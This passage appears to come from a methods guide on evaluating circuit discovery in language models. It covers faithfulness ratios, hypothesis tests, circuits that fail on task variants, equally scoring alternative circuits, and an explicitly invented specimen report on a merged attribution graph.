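In the first calculation, the overestimate for one state cancels the underestimate for the other. Miller and colleagues found that the second calculation gave much higher scores than the first for the Mary and John circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the researchers recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

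Extreme scores for single prompts can be misleading too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that they usually occur when the network's own effect, the denominator of the ratio, is close to zero. On one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger circuit. If the network's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the two effects differ by only 0.2. If the network's effect is 5 and the circuit's is 4, the faithfulness is 0.8, although the difference is five times as large. Reporting the difference alongside the ratio avoids this confusion.

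Averaging also affects which components end up in the graph. Many methods average each connection's score over all prompts and keep the connections with the largest absolute averages. A connection that raises the answer's logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average of zero, so these methods would drop it.

Tuning on the test prompts inflates a score, as it did when Birardi and Paulo chose the best settings for each pair. To guard against a related problem, they applied the grouping method they had developed on state capitals, unchanged, to three other kinds of question. Bayat Makou and colleagues used separate prompts for finding circuits, choosing the pruning threshold and testing. They chose the threshold on a control set of tokens and used it for every frequency range, so differences between the circuits couldn't come from tuning each range separately.

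### Strict tests and random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced a single score with three tests. First, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the network on a given input as the network is to outperform the circuit. Second, when the circuit is removed, the network's performance should be unrelated to its original performance. Third, the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits built by hand into small transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed the second and third tests, one passed only the third, and two, including the Mary and John circuit, passed none.

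The four discovered circuits were still far better than chance. The Mary and John circuit matched the network more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. A circuit can be much better than random and yet be an incomplete explanation with unnecessary parts. For a merged graph, the equivalent comparison is with the random groupings in a grain sweep.

The first test counts only which side is higher, so it can miss errors caused by merging. In the mixed states of the running example, the merged graph predicts too much half the time and too little half the time. It would pass the test even though every prediction is off by 1. The test therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how far apart the two sides are.

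### Circuits that fail on variants of their task

A score applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test, and small changes to a task can matter. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

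In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then must name the object in a particular box. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A report based only on questions about the first object would have missed this failure.

Combining the variants in one dataset can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B:

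| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores well on both tasks, but it is mostly a combination of the two separate circuits, with only 2% of its connections found in neither. A supernode built from a mixture of prompts could similarly contain two largely unrelated sets of features that work on different prompts. Rai and colleagues suggest sorting prompts by which connections matter on each one before looking for circuits. The results for each type of prompt then show whether the sorting was useful.

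Wu and colleagues found that rephrasing a prompt can lead to a different circuit. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no connections with circuits from the other. In one case, an intervention designed to encourage plural verbs on one sentence encouraged singular verbs on another. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in endless ways. This conclusion may be too pessimistic for tasks with a limited format, but the differences they found are a good reason to list the templates and give the results for each.

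### Different circuits with equally good scores

Even on a fixed set of prompts, more than one circuit can get a top score. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the Mary and John task when all connections outside the circuit are set to zero, and penalized each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. They found one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both ranked the correct name higher every time, but they shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

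Removing either circuit reduced the network's accuracy to about 46%, which suggests that both matter. However, zeroing more than a thousand connections could also lower accuracy by damaging the network generally. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, because the circuits only had to rank one name above the other. Two circuits that tie on accuracy might well differ on KL divergence or on interventions that change several things at once.

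Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without deliberately looking for differences. Their repeated searches produced different circuits that worked about equally well, so they recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. They also report the smallest accuracy advantage their test could have detected, which was between 0.013 and 0.026 depending on the model. Without such a figure, readers can't tell whether "no difference" means that two circuits are equivalent or that the test was too weak.

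Groupings can tie in the same way. Suppose y = 3a + b + 3c + d, and on ordinary inputs a equals b and c equals d. Grouping a with c and b with d is exact. Grouping a with b and c with d also predicts y perfectly on ordinary inputs, although the two groupings have no group in common. Swapping members separately distinguishes them. If all four vary independently, the first grouping is still exact, but the second leaves 20% of the variance unexplained.

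Sometimes, however, no intervention can separate the candidate groupings. If y = 2a + 2b + 2c + 2d, all 15 ways of dividing the four components into groups predict y exactly under every intervention. A grouping with a perfect score is therefore adequate for y, but it may not be the only correct one. The choice then has to depend on something else, such as readability or the effects on other outputs, and a report should mention the other groupings that did about as well.

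### A specimen report

The following report is invented, including the model, the prompts and all the figures. Errors are absolute differences between the predicted and actual change in the correct capital's logit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The merged graph predicts how changes to its features affect the logit of the correct state capital. |
| Partition | 120 features in six groups: "city" (22), "state" (31), "capital" (18), "say a capital" (14), "say the answer" (25) and "other" (10). An appendix lists every member. |
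| Summary values | Each group's total activation, with each feature weighted by its average effect on the output. Groups and weights come from 300 development prompts. |
| Test prompts | 200 new prompts, half in the original wording and half in a new one. |
| Interventions | Ten per prompt. Five copy a group's whole state from another prompt, and five copy its members from separate prompts. Attention is free to change in the network. |
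| Size of the effects | The average change is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 2.5. |
| Average error | 0.60 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.65, from resampling whole prompts). |
| Variance unexplained | 12%. |
| Worst error | 4.1. With 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of such prompts would produce a larger error in ten interventions of this kind. |
| Error against the network at each stage | Replacement model 0.35, pruned graph 0.42, merged graph 0.60. |
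| Difference from the previous stage | Replacement model 0.35, pruning 0.15, merging 0.31. These add up to more than 0.60 because some errors cancel. |
| Controls | Predicting no change gives an average error of 2.0. One hundred random groupings with the same group sizes average 1.45, and the best of them has an error of 1.38. |
| Other groupings | A second clustering method puts 17 features in different groups and has an error of 0.62. The test can't separate the two (95% interval for the difference −0.03 to 0.07). |

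The average error depends on both the wording and the type of swap:

| Intervention | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group from one prompt | 0.30 (0.26 to 0.34) | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.57) |
| Members from separate prompts | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.68) | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

Behaviour that the graph does not predict:

- *Mixed states.* In 60 tests, the swap activated features for two different states at once. The average error was 1.9, and the graph usually overestimated the logit of the correct capital.
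- *The network's mistakes.* The network gave a wrong answer on 24 of the 200 prompts before any intervention, usually the state's largest city. The graph predicted the correct capital on 19 of those 24.
- *Changes in attention.* The graph treats attention as fixed, so it can't predict when an intervention will make the network attend to a different city.
- *Individual features.* The graph predicts group totals and the output. It makes no prediction about which members of a group will change.
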